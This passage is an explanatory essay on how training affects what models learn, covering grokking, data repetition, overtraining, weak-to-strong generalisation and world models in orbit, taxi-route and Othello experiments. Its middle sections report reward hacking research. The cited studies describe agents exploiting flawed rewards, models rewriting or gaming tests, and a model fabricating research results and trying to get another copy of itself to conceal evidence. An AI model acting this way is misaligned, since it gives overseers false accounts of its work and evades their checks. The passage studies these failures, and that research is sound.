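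Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, took apart small networks trained on modular addition to find out which rule they had learned. It was rotation. To add 9 and 5 on an ordinary clock, one can turn the hand through 270 degrees and then another 150. That makes 420 degrees, which is the same position as 60 degrees, or 2 o'clock. The networks did this with trigonometry, in steps that *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) sets out. For addition modulo 113:

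1. Convert a and b into the cosines and sines of the angles wa and wb, where w = 2πk/113, for a few whole numbers k.
2. Combine them with the school identity cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb), and its counterpart for the sine.
3. Score every possible answer c by cos(w(a + b − c)), which is 1 when c is correct, and add up the scores for all the values of k.

Several values of k are necessary because a single value barely separates the correct answer from some wrong ones. With k = 1, an answer that is off by one still scores 0.998. With k = 30, that answer scores about −0.10, but one that is off by 49 scores 0.998. Only the correct answer scores 1 on both. Nanda and colleagues confirmed their account by examining the weights and by removing parts of the calculation and checking the effect.

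Training can pass through three phases, in which the network memorises answers, forms a general rule, and then loses the memorised answers during cleanup. The rule develops gradually while test results are still poor. According to *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), the memorised answers act as noise that obscures the rule, and test performance jumps only during cleanup.

This is the strongest evidence that more training on a fixed signal can produce insight. The rule works on new cases, and people have extracted it and could reuse it. It works less well when conditions change, since a network with symbols for only 113 numbers can't add modulo 127. Training also doesn't always lead to the same rule. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reviews experiments in which other settings produced different mechanisms for the same task.

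The conditions are also very unusual. The data contain no errors, an exact rule generates them, and the training set covers a large share of all possible cases. When the rule was x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, the network did not generalise within 100,000 steps, even with 95% of the problems in its training set. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) induced grokking on images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on arithmetic. They traced the delay to how training and test error depend on the size of the weights, which suggests that the long delay is due more to the training set-up than to arithmetic itself.

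Model size also affects the delay between memorising and generalising. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026), the range of sizes that consistently showed this delay shrank as the modulus in the arithmetic task increased. At moduli of 193, 197 and 199, no size tested showed it in all ten runs. *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (2025) found smaller delays in language models, which memorised different groups of examples at different times and later improved on related tests. It found no point at which a model had memorised most of its data and only later began to generalise everywhere. *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (2026) notes that one study of large models tested them only after further fine-tuning, so it isn't clear how much of the effect came from the original training.

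### How many times can a model read the same text?

Developers of language models may soon face a milder version of the same situation. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that the computing power spent on pretraining, the initial training on a large body of text, grows fourfold each year, while the text on the web grows by about 3%. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) recounts that Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that a few passes through the same text were nearly as good as new text, but that the returns then fell sharply. Kim and colleagues found that more passes eventually do harm, although the formula from the 2023 study implied that they never would.

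Kim and colleagues fixed the data at 200 million tokens (words or pieces of words) and let computation grow as far as it was useful. With the usual settings, too many passes over the data or too many parameters made predictions of new text worse. A model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million, even after the researchers tuned the number of passes for each.

Much stronger weight decay, up to about 30 times the standard amount, fixed this. Loss, which measures how badly a model predicts new text, then fell steadily with model size and closely followed

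loss = 0.05 / N^1.02 + 3.43

where N is the number of parameters in billions. At 1.4 billion parameters, the formula leaves only about 0.035 to gain from making the model larger still. Averaging the predictions of several separately trained models worked better. The researchers estimated that unlimited numbers of unlimited-size models would reach a loss of 3.17, against 3.75 for the standard method. In terms of the typical probability that a model gives to the correct next token, that is an improvement from about 2.4% to 4.2%.

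The standard method would need roughly five times as much text to match this. The models in the best groups were individually more overfitted, presumably because averaging cancelled their separate errors. The gains also carried over to three question-answering benchmarks held out until the end of the project.

These limits are extrapolated from four model sizes, but like the ceiling on preference data, they leave little room for improvement from more computation. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) reached a compatible result with hundreds of models and up to 16 passes over the data. Larger models overfitted faster on repeated text, and strong weight decay reduced the overfitting by about 70%.

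### Can a model train for too long?

Overtraining can harm a model even when it isn't overfitting its training text. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal et al., 2025) studied OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters whose developers published versions from different stages of training. Before fine-tuning, the version trained on 3 trillion tokens beat the one trained on 2.3 trillion. After both were fine-tuned on the same conversations, the 3-trillion-token version did up to 3% worse at following instructions and about 2% worse on a set of science questions. Its general performance had dropped to the level of a version trained on half as much text.

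Springer and colleagues found that longer training makes a model more fragile, so that the same change to its weights harms its performance more. They showed this by adding random noise to the weights of small models, and proved a version of it for simple linear networks, which learn strong patterns first and weak ones later. Learning a pattern of strength s improves the network by s², but noise in the weights then damages that pattern, which makes the network worse by at least cs, where c depends on the noise. If c = 0.2, a pattern of strength 0.5 may still be worth learning, but learning one of strength 0.1 makes the noisy network worse overall.

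This is over-optimisation in the strict sense, with the pretraining score as the proxy and the quality of the fine-tuned model as the true objective. Validation on held-out pretraining text wouldn't reveal it. The effect didn't appear in OLMo models with 7 billion parameters trained on up to 3 trillion tokens, and it isn't known whether it would appear with more text. Making smaller adjustments to the model during fine-tuning can delay the effect, though sometimes the model then learns less from the new data.

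Stopping fine-tuning too soon may be a more common mistake than continuing it for too long. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models on about 20,000 mathematics problems with long worked solutions, all ending in a correct answer. After one pass through the data, a 14-billion-parameter model was much better at mathematics but had improved little elsewhere and had become worse at following instructions. Over eight passes, its results in other subjects typically dipped, recovered and then passed their starting level. Its scores rose from 37.5% to 55.1% on programming problems and from 44.1% to 63.3% on graduate-level science questions.

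Repetition even outperformed variety when the number of training steps was fixed. Eight passes through 2,500 problems gave 61.7% on a mathematics competition, against 48.0% for one pass through 20,000. Ren and colleagues then made the training increasingly aggressive to find out where overfitting starts. The learning rate sets how large each adjustment is, and developers normally reduce it as training goes on.

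| Learning rate | Passes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00005, reduced over time | 8 | General improvement |
| 0.00005, reduced over time | 16 | Stable or still improving on most tests |
| 0.00005, constant | 16 | Late decline on some tests outside mathematics |
| 0.0001, constant | 16 | Broad decline, including in mathematics |

Clear overfitting therefore required many passes over the training data at a high learning rate that was never reduced. This finding applies to a fairly strong model trained on carefully checked solutions. Training the same model on lower-quality solutions reduced its score on programming problems to 20.4%, and weaker models tended to copy the length of the worked solutions without reasoning better.

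As reasoning improved, however, the models became more willing to answer harmful requests, and sometimes justified this by reasoning that the answer would serve educational purposes. Training rewarded correct mathematics, and the data contained nothing about when to refuse.

### When all the labels share an error

The models wouldn't have learned when to refuse even with more worked solutions of the same kind, more parameters or stronger weight decay. The recoveries in double descent and grokking all depend on training data that is right, either exactly or on average. In the regression example, 98% of the damage from random noise disappears because each case's noise is different and the model can store it where it barely affects predictions for new cases. If every label instead overstated the useful feature's effect by a fifth, the model would keep about 99% of the error, because it reproduces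 that feature's apparent effect almost completely.

Grokking is no more selective. If someone filled in the addition table with answers that were all one too high, the network could learn to add and then add one. It would get every held-back problem "right", because the same person filled in those answers too. (A model that represents its subject well may still have learned it from a faulty signal, so good internal representations don't settle the matter either.)

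Extra training can even favour the faulty rule. Suppose the company replaces its twenty date tests with a million, all generated by an old program that treats every fourth year as a leap year. In the real calendar, 2100, 2200 and 2300 are not leap years. A small model that had stored a few answers would get some of those dates wrong at random. A larger model with strong weight decay would find the rule behind all million answers, which is simpler than the real one. It would then miscount the days across February 2100 every time.

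## Do more capable systems exploit flaws in their scores more?

A larger model that learns the old program's leap-year rule only copies someone else's mistake. A capable system may also find and exploit a flaw in its score that nobody had noticed. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the intended task.

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested whether more capable agents exploit flaws in their rewards more. They trained agents on nine deliberately wrong rewards in simulations of road traffic, a city's COVID response and insulin treatment, and in the video game Riverraid. They varied capability mainly by making the agents' networks 100 to 10,000 times larger, and recorded both the wrong reward and the true one.

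### The car that stopped merging

In one of the traffic simulations, cars join a motorway from a slip road. Most of the cars follow a model of human driving, and the agent controls the acceleration of the rest. The designer wants short journeys, but the agent's reward is the average speed of the cars. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the motorway traffic a little. Networks above a certain size learned to stop on the slip road and stay there.

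Suppose there are ten cars on the motorway and one on the slip road. If the eleventh car merges, all of them travel at 25 metres per second. If it stops, the other ten travel at 30 and the average across all eleven is about 27.3. An agent rewarded for average speed therefore scores higher when the eleventh car stays on the slip road, even though its driver never arrives.

The true reward fell under five of the nine wrong rewards, and in four of those cases it dropped suddenly at a threshold. Nobody could have predicted these sudden drops by extrapolating from smaller networks. Pan and colleagues also tried to detect the change automatically by comparing each agent's behaviour with a trusted agent's, but every detector in their table did little better than chance on at least one of five tasks.

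Other kinds of capability sometimes had the same effect. In Riverraid, longer training on a wrong reward raised the true reward at first and then lowered it. When the traffic agent could control its acceleration more finely, its proxy score stayed about the same but the true reward fell. Giving the COVID agent better information through more infection testing lowered the true reward slightly.

In the other four cases the flaw did no such harm. For example, one Riverraid reward encouraged agents to survive as long as possible while shooting as little as possible, although the true objective was the game score. Larger networks steered better and survived longer, so they passed more checkpoints and scored more points.

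Whether some of these results count as failures also depends on which objective is treated as the true one. In the insulin simulation, larger networks reduced the patient's risk of dangerously low blood sugar, which the proxy measured, but used more insulin to do it. A doctor might well have preferred the larger networks, but Pan and colleagues counted this as a failure because their true objective was the patient's expected cost, at $1,350 for an emergency visit and $0.32 for a unit of insulin.

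Gao, Schulman and Hilton found no comparable effect of size in their two language models, perhaps because even the smaller one could produce the answers that their reward models scored too highly.

### Finding a flaw, recognising it and declining to use it

The traffic agent received the positions and speeds of nearby cars and a reward, and neither indicated that the designer cared about the car on the slip road. A language model, by contrast, can read its instructions and has learned from a great deal of text about what programmers want. It may find a flaw in its score, recognise that using the flaw would defeat the purpose of the task, and decline to use it.

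More capable models should be better at finding and recognising flaws in their scores. Whether they then exploit those flaws depends on what their training encouraged, which a developer can change separately. A low rate of reward hacking can therefore reflect a lack of ability as well as restraint. A coding model that is too weak to work out how its tests operate won't hack them, even if nothing in its training discourages it, and its successor may hack more simply because it understands more.

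### Tests that no honest program can pass

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) built *ImpossibleBench* by taking programming tasks from two existing collections and altering the tests to contradict the written descriptions. In the date example, the description would specify the correct number of days, while one test would require a number that was off by one. They told the models to follow the description, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if they found a faulty test. A program could pass only by violating the description, so the ideal pass rate was zero.

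More capable models generally cheated more on coding tasks that researchers had altered so that a model could pass only by cheating, but Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7. On 349 tasks from real software projects, GPT-5 passed 76% when the researchers had changed one expected answer. When they instead added a test that contradicted an existing one, GPT-5 passed 54%, Claude Opus 4.1 50% and OpenAI's o3 49%. Models cheated much less on short programming puzzles, where GPT-5's rate was 2.9% with one changed answer.

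Small changes to the instructions had large effects. On puzzles with contradictory tests, GPT-5's rate was 92% under loose instructions and 1% under the strictest, while o3's fell from over 85% to 33%. On the software projects, Zhong and colleagues offered the models an explicit way to hand a faulty task to a human. This cut GPT-5's rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. The offer didn't make GPT-5 any better at programming, so in most of these cases it must already have been able to notice the contradiction, and the offer changed whether it declined the task.

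It isn't always clear whether a model has recognised what it is doing. Claude Opus 4.1 once justified code that contradicted the description by saying that it kept the program compatible with older versions. Zhong and colleagues couldn't tell whether this was an excuse or a misunderstanding, and another model they used to detect cheating accepted the explanation. These rates don't show how often models cheat in ordinary work, where an honest solution usually exists.

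### Rates across generations

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on tasks that they could solve honestly but that also offered shortcuts, such as skipping a required check or copying an answer left in a nearby file. A program classified what the models did from complete logs of their actions.

| Model | Tasks solved | Exploit rate, standard tasks | Exploit rate, harder tasks |
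|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 82.0% | 0.6% | 3.4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 84.0% | 3.9% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.2% | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.5% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| GPT-4o | 79.5% | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| o1 | 86.7% | 6.8% | 12.4% |
| o3 | 87.9% | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.8% | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 81.2% | 13.9% | 22.3% |

Anthropic's Claude models solved more tasks with each generation, while their exploit rate rose and then fell. The exploit rate of OpenAI's models rose from GPT-4o to o1 to o3. Claude Opus 4.5 and o3 solved almost the same share of the tasks, so capability can't explain why Opus 4.5's exploit rate on the standard versions was zero while o3's was nearly 12%.

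Training probably explains some of it. The two DeepSeek models share an architecture and their initial training on text, but DeepSeek then trained V3 mainly on example answers and R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone. Thaman cautioned that the comparison doesn't isolate reinforcement learning, because all of the models' later training differs. *Countdown-Code* (2026) provides more direct evidence. It trained small models on a task with an exploitable score, then tested them on different programming problems. After the training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct cheated on 38% of these problems, up from 3%, even though they called for different ways of cheating.

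Every model in Thaman's test had a higher exploit rate on the harder tasks, where the shortcuts were the same but a successful honest solution typically took 23 steps instead of 12. For the two newest Claude models, the increase was too small to be statistically reliable. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, also found that attempts to obtain the answer were concentrated on the hardest problems, and argued that they are a learned shortcut and not a sign of intelligence. By contrast, Zhong and colleagues found more cheating on impossible versions of easy tasks than of harder ones. The two results are compatible because making honest work harder makes an unchanged shortcut more attractive, but honest work cannot succeed on an impossible task, so only the difficulty of cheating matters there.

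Among models that showed their reasoning, 72% of exploits came with an explicit justification, often that the shortcut would save time. Thaman suggested that models often treat exploits as ordinary problem-solving. If so, they have found a flaw without recognising it as one. But written reasoning doesn't always reflect how a model reached its decision. Restricting file access and checking results more strictly cut the average exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the share of tasks solved barely changed.

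A low rate of hacking on one test doesn't guarantee a low rate on another. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely hacked and often won honestly across 21 games containing planted flaws. However, a model's tendency to exploit one kind of flaw didn't predict its tendency to exploit another.

Results also depend on what researchers count as hacking. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) had agents write 30 large programs, from a simple file reader to an operating system's core. The agents could run tests of each feature separately, but the researchers hid other tests that combined the features. Nearly all agents passed almost all the visible tests. Stronger models did better on the hidden tests, so the gap between their two scores was smaller, though never zero. The worst gaps grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase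 in program size. Letting agents search for longer didn't reliably close the gap, and often widened the worst gaps.

Zhao and colleagues treated the whole gap as reward hacking. One agent did write a 2,900-line "compiler" that only recognised the test inputs, like the program with twenty stored dates. But a program whose features fail in combination may just be badly built. Stronger models may have smaller gaps because they are better engineers, rather than because they take fewer shortcuts.

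### When cheating hides what a model can do

Reward hacking also makes capability hard to measure. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates a model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes the test as more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. METR (2026) reported in June that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model it had evaluated with its standard set-up. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. Its estimate of Sol's time horizon depended almost entirely on how it scored the cheating attempts.

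| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (the usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR didn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. To see how they can differ so much, suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves three honestly, cheats on five and fails two. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, which is the usual method, 80% if it counts as success, and 60% (three out of five) if the tasks it cheated on are excluded. The time horizon is the task length at which success drops to 50%, so tasks of this length are beyond the horizon under the usual method and within it under the other two.

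Each method also measures something different. Counting cheating as failure shows how often the model did the work as intended, but it may underestimate the model's ability, because the model might have been able to do some of those tasks without cheating. Counting cheating as success shows how often the model can get a passing score. Leaving out the cheating attempts would be reasonable if they were a random sample, but METR found that doing so left no data for several of the most informative long tasks.

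By the usual method, GPT-5.6 Sol was roughly level with the earlier Claude Opus 4.6, according to Transformer. A developer whose new model cheats more could therefore appear to have made no progress, or enormous progress, depending on a scoring rule. METR relied instead on the long-term trend and on other test results that OpenAI had shared, and concluded that the model was not far ahead of the best existing ones. (OpenAI had the right to review METR's post before publication. METR said that it didn't change its conclusions as a result.)

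OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) acknowledges "instances of the model cheating on tasks and fabricating research results", as R&D World reported. METR was partly reassured by how visible this behaviour was, because it suggested that OpenAI would also detect worse behaviour. It added that much less visible misbehaviour in future models could be more concerning, because the models might have learned to avoid detection. In some incidents that OpenAI shared with METR, the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence.

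A fall in the measured rate can therefore mean that a model cheats less often or that it hides its cheating better. Concealment is less likely to explain the falls in Thaman's test, because the researchers' software logged every command and file access. However, the classifier could only catch the kinds of exploit it had rules for.

### Students that outperform their teachers

So far, greater capability has either made a flawed score more dangerous or had an effect that depended on the model's training. It can also help a model do well despite the flaws. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) trained a small model on correct answers, had it label new examples, and then trained a much stronger model on those labels alone, mistakes included. The small model stood in for human supervisors who will have to judge work they don't fully understand.

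They measured the result by the share of the performance gap that the student recovered:

share recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

The ceiling is the accuracy the strong model reaches when it trains on correct answers. If the teacher is right 60% of the time, the student 75% and the ceiling is 90%, the student has recovered half the gap between the teacher and the ceiling. A student that copied its teacher would recover none of it.

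GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap on 22 sets of language tasks when trained on labels from a model at the level of GPT-2. Results on chess puzzles were mixed. Students usually recovered only about 10% when predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, which is the job of a reward model. Burns and colleagues suggested that the strong model had already learned much of what it needs in its initial training, and that the labels mainly indicate which task to do.

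With further training, the student also learned to predict the systematic errors in the teacher's labels. When the student was much stronger than the teacher, its accuracy often rose and then fell well before it had gone through the data once, so repetition can't have caused the fall. Stopping training at the best moment, as judged by the correct answers, raised the share recovered by about 15 percentage points on language tasks and 5 on reward modelling, but a real supervisor wouldn't have those answers. On language tasks, stopping according to the teacher's own labels gave a result about 10 points worse than stopping according to the correct ones.

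Larger students nevertheless agreed with fewer of their teacher's mistakes than smaller students. Burns and colleagues strengthened this tendency by also rewarding the student for confidence in its own predictions, even where they contradicted the labels. With the weakest teacher and the strongest student, this raised the typical share recovered on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. The added reward contained no new information about the correct answers, so the improvement must have come from what the student had already learned. However, none of their methods worked in every setting, and they warned that future models may imitate people's errors more easily than GPT-4 imitated a small model's errors.

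Later work supports both halves of this result. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, a student outperforms its teacher by at least the amount by which the two disagree. If the teacher's error is 5 and the disagreement is 2, the student's error is at most 3. Roughly, this holds when the student can represent the truth but can't represent all of the teacher's mistakes, so what it fails to copy is the teacher's error. A student flexible enough to copy every label doesn't get this advantage. The paper, which also reports experiments with language models, advises against training the strong model for too long.

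### Consistent errors or a mess?

In all these experiments, systems fail by reliably doing what their scores reward. Failures can also be erratic. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) asked which kind of failure dominates as models become more capable. Sohl-Dickstein, whose essay set out the argument from a fixed signal, was a co-author.

They gave models the same task many times, at least 30 in most cases, and split the average error into two parts:

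error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers differ from one attempt to the next. Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always answers 14 has a squared bias of 16 and no variance. A model that answers 6 half the time and 14 the other half has no bias and a variance of 16. Both have an average squared error of 16, but only the first is always wrong in the same direction. Hägele and colleagues define a model's incoherence as the share of its error that comes from variance.

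On science questions, coding tasks and safety questionnaires, incoherence rose as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. This held even when the researchers compared longer and shorter attempts at the same task. The effect of model size was less clear. In the Qwen3 family, larger models made fewer errors overall. Their remaining errors were more consistent on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest ones, though the result for the hardest questions was noisy. Averaging several attempts reduced variance, but a model that acts in the world often can't undo what it did on its first attempt.

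Hägele and colleagues concluded that failures of advanced AI may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. This is a reason to doubt that capable systems will usually exploit their scores efficiently. But incoherence is a share of the error, so it can rise even as both incoherent and systematic errors become rarer. The researchers also believed that the objectives in their tasks had no serious flaws. They worried that bias from a badly specified objective would come to dominate as more capable models made fewer errors of every other kind. Their coding tasks can't settle the matter, because the correct result was defined as passing every test, so a model that cheated to pass them all would have counted as making no error.

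## Does accurate prediction show that a system understands its subject?

A model can also earn a nearly perfect score legitimately and still miss the laws that govern its subject. In the 17th century, the astronomer Johannes Kepler found that each planet follows an ellipse with the sun at one focus. His rule predicted orbits very accurately, but it didn't explain them and was little use for anything else. Isaac Newton's law of gravitation explained the ellipses and applied to tides and falling apples. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network that learns to predict orbits also learns Newton's law.

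### A model of the planets

They simulated ten million solar systems with up to ten planets each and recorded the positions of the sun and planets at regular intervals. They then trained a transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, to predict the next position. Its predictions were very accurate on new solar systems. One step ahead, its average squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming the planet had stayed where it was. A hundred steps ahead, it was about 1,000 times smaller.

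To find out what else the model had learned, Vafa and colleagues looked at its inductive bias, which is a learner's tendency to fill gaps in its data in one way and not another. In Newton's mechanics, the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of the sun and planet make up the system's *state*, and the state determines everything that happens next. Someone who understands this will treat two planets in the same state alike, however different their past paths look. The test had three steps:

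1. Invent a quantity that depends only on the state, and compute 100 examples of it.
2. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the model on those examples, and record its predictions for new orbits.
3. Repeat this with 100 invented quantities, and check whether orbits in similar states get similar predictions.

A single copy may predict wrongly because 100 examples leave many possibilities open. Across 100 copies, though, a model that relies on the state should make similar predictions for similar states and different predictions for different ones. The orbit model often failed to do either, even when the states were very similar or very different.

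Vafa and colleagues also fine-tuned the model to predict the gravitational force on a planet. By Newton's law, this force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. A program searched for a short formula that matched the model's predictions. It returned a different formula for each of five samples of predictions, and none was Newton's law. One was cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which leaves out distance. When the predictions came from a simple method that was given the true states, the same search found Newton's law all five times.

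A search like this returns some formula even when the predictions are mostly noise. The five formulas are therefore good evidence that the predictions didn't follow Newton's law, but weaker evidence for the researchers' suggestion that the model had learned different rules of thumb for different cases. In a smaller test, the researchers gave three 2025 language models (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) a planet's path and 10 of its 450 force values, without saying what the values represented. Most of the models' guesses for the rest were poor, although their training text contains plenty of physics.

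### Why did it miss the law?

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces the failure partly to how the model received positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input indicated that interval 3,500 lies next to interval 3,501. The trained model had reconstructed this order only roughly, and calculating a force requires accurate distances. In simpler experiments, reducing the number of intervals from 7,000 to 128 helped greatly, while enlarging the network's internal representation of each interval hardly helped.

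The model's long memory was another obstacle. With many past positions available, it could fit an ellipse and continue the curve, as Kepler would have done. Newton's mechanics needs only two positions. For a short time step Δt,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt²

The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line at constant speed. The last term is the effect of gravity, since acceleration is force divided by mass. A model that receives only the latest positions can't continue a long curve, so it has to compute the acceleration. Liu and colleagues imposed this restriction on a model with continuous coordinates, and added noise during training so that small errors wouldn't build up. That model did form an internal representation of the force.

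More optimisation pressure would probably not have achieved this, since the original model had already gone through its 20 billion tokens 25 times. But Liu and colleagues knew in advance that gravity depends only on the present state. Someone studying an unknown law wouldn't know which shortcut to remove.

### The taxi driver and the detour

Vafa, Chen and colleagues trained transformers on taxi routes through Manhattan (*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, 2024). Each route consisted of a starting point, a destination and a list of turns, such as "north, northeast, east". The models never received a map. One model, trained on shortest routes, found the shortest route between new pairs of points 97% of the time, and nearly all its turns were legal.

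Legal moves can be weak evidence of understanding, as a version of Connect Four shows. Players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 discs high, and a move is legal unless the column is full. A program that ignores the board and picks columns at random will make a legal move in more than 99% of positions. So Vafa and colleagues added harder tests. In one, the model chose a route turn by turn, but they sometimes replaced its choice with a random legal turn. The model then had to find another way to the destination.

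| Routes used in training | No detours | 1% of turns | 10% of turns | 50% of turns | 75% of turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 99% valid | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Random walks | 99% valid | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |

The shortest routes in the training data averaged roughly 38 turns. If each turn has a 1% chance of a detour, about a third of such routes will contain at least one. The share of valid routes fell by almost a third, so a single wrong turn was usually enough to ruin a route. Shortest routes contain no wrong turns, so the training data had no examples of recovering from one, whereas random walks contain many such examples.

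The random-walk model also had far more data, but that is unlikely to explain the difference. A third model, trained on the shortest routes under slightly altered street lengths, had ten times as many routes as the shortest-route model and handled detours no better.

Vafa and colleagues then reconstructed the street map implied by the random-walk model's routes. The map included streets with physically impossible directions and flyovers across other streets, and they concluded that even this model was very far from having recovered the real map. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, disputed this after examining the same model's internal activity. For 99.6% of intersections, they could tell from that activity whether the taxi was there with at least 90% accuracy. When they altered the activity to move the taxi's encoded position to another intersection,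 the model made the correct move from the new position in 93% of 200 trials, compared with none when the activity was left unaltered.

Beckmann and colleagues argue that the model had a good map but sometimes lost track of its position. It stored thousands of intersections in overlapping patterns of activity. When it was on a long trip and still far from the destination, a situation that was very rare in training, the signal for its current position weakened and the pattern for a wrong intersection could override it. Strengthening the correct signal raised the share of rides without an illegal move from 91.5% to 97.3%.

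The shortest-route model had no such map. By the same measure, Beckmann and colleagues could identify only 12.7% of its intersections. A much narrower network trained on random walks scored 99.7%, so network size is unlikely to explain the difference. Vafa and colleagues, using a different method, had correctly read the current position from the shortest-route model 91% of the time, so the exact figure depends on the method.

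### A board that nobody showed the model

Othello provides the best-known evidence that predicting moves can produce a model of a game. Two players place discs on a 64-square board, and each move flips the opposing discs it encloses, so which moves are legal depends on the whole position. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) trained a transformer on lists of moves, without giving it the rules or a board. The researchers could still recover the position from the network's internal activity by training a small separate model, called a probe.

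A probe can find information that the network doesn't use, but Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, found that the network's internal representation of the pieces causally affects its choice of moves. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) extended the probing to several other language models.

In a 2025 study, Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned Othello models to reproduce the board. Many of the reproduced boards contained errors, but these boards often had exactly the right set of legal moves. The models also tended to treat different positions alike if they allowed the same moves. Training had rewarded legal moves, and the models seemed to have kept about as much information about the board as they needed to produce them.

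That knowledge was still useful for other tasks. After fine-tuning, a transformer trained on Othello moves correctly identified which colour had more discs 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for the same network without that earlier training. So the evidence supports a partial model of the board that was shaped by the original task but is useful beyond it.

The choice of training games also mattered. The 2024 study by Vafa and colleagues compared a model trained on championship games with one trained on synthetic games made up of random legal moves. Both predicted legal moves well, and probes could read the board from both. When the researchers forced unexpected moves, the championship model failed immediately, while the other kept playing almost entirely legal games. Championship players avoid most of the positions that bad moves lead to, so their games cover less of what the rules allow.

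### Do capable models come to agree?

If many tasks depend on one underlying structure, models trained on different tasks might all learn it. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposed that this is happening. A representation here is the pattern of internal activity a network produces for an input, and two networks have similar representations if they place the same items close together. For example, a vision model might place pictures of dogs near pictures of wolves, and a language model might do the same with their captions. Huh and colleagues found that these distances become more similar between vision and language models as the models get larger. They suggested that the models are converging on a shared statistical model of reality.

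One proposed reason is that fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few. A model needs one fact about a city to say whether the city is in the northern hemisphere, but it needs something like a map to give distances and directions between cities as well.

In *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, Park (2026) tested this by training models on seven geometric tasks involving 5,075 real cities, such as giving the distance between two cities or the angle formed by three. The models received the answers and code names for the cities, but never the coordinates. Models trained on a single task were accurate at it but organised the cities in very different ways. Models trained on two or three tasks organised them much more alike, even when they had no tasks in common. Models could not learn to judge whether two line segments cross when trained on that task alone, but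 they could when trained on any other task as well. Meng, Yang and colleagues (2026) report similar initial results in *Studying the Effects of Task Diversity Using Small Mathematical Worlds*, with models developing richer internal representations when they learn more tasks.

A model with a shared map could not always add to it. Park introduced 100 invented cities in the Atlantic to the model trained on all seven tasks. The model could use the cities to some extent in every task when it learned about them from angles, but only for distances when it learned about them from distances.

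The evidence that large models converge depends on how researchers measure agreement. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) adjusted the measurements for agreement expected by chance. According to *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026), larger models still agreed more about which items are nearest neighbours after the adjustment, but the growth in one broader measure of similarity largely disappeared. Shi and colleagues argue that the adjustment itself can remove this growth, so broader convergence remains an open question. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) found that convergence weakens as researchers require distances to match more exactly.

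There is also no consensus on what the models are converging to, according to *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026). *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) warns that some of the apparent agreement among the models may be spurious correlation.

### The same picture from different networks

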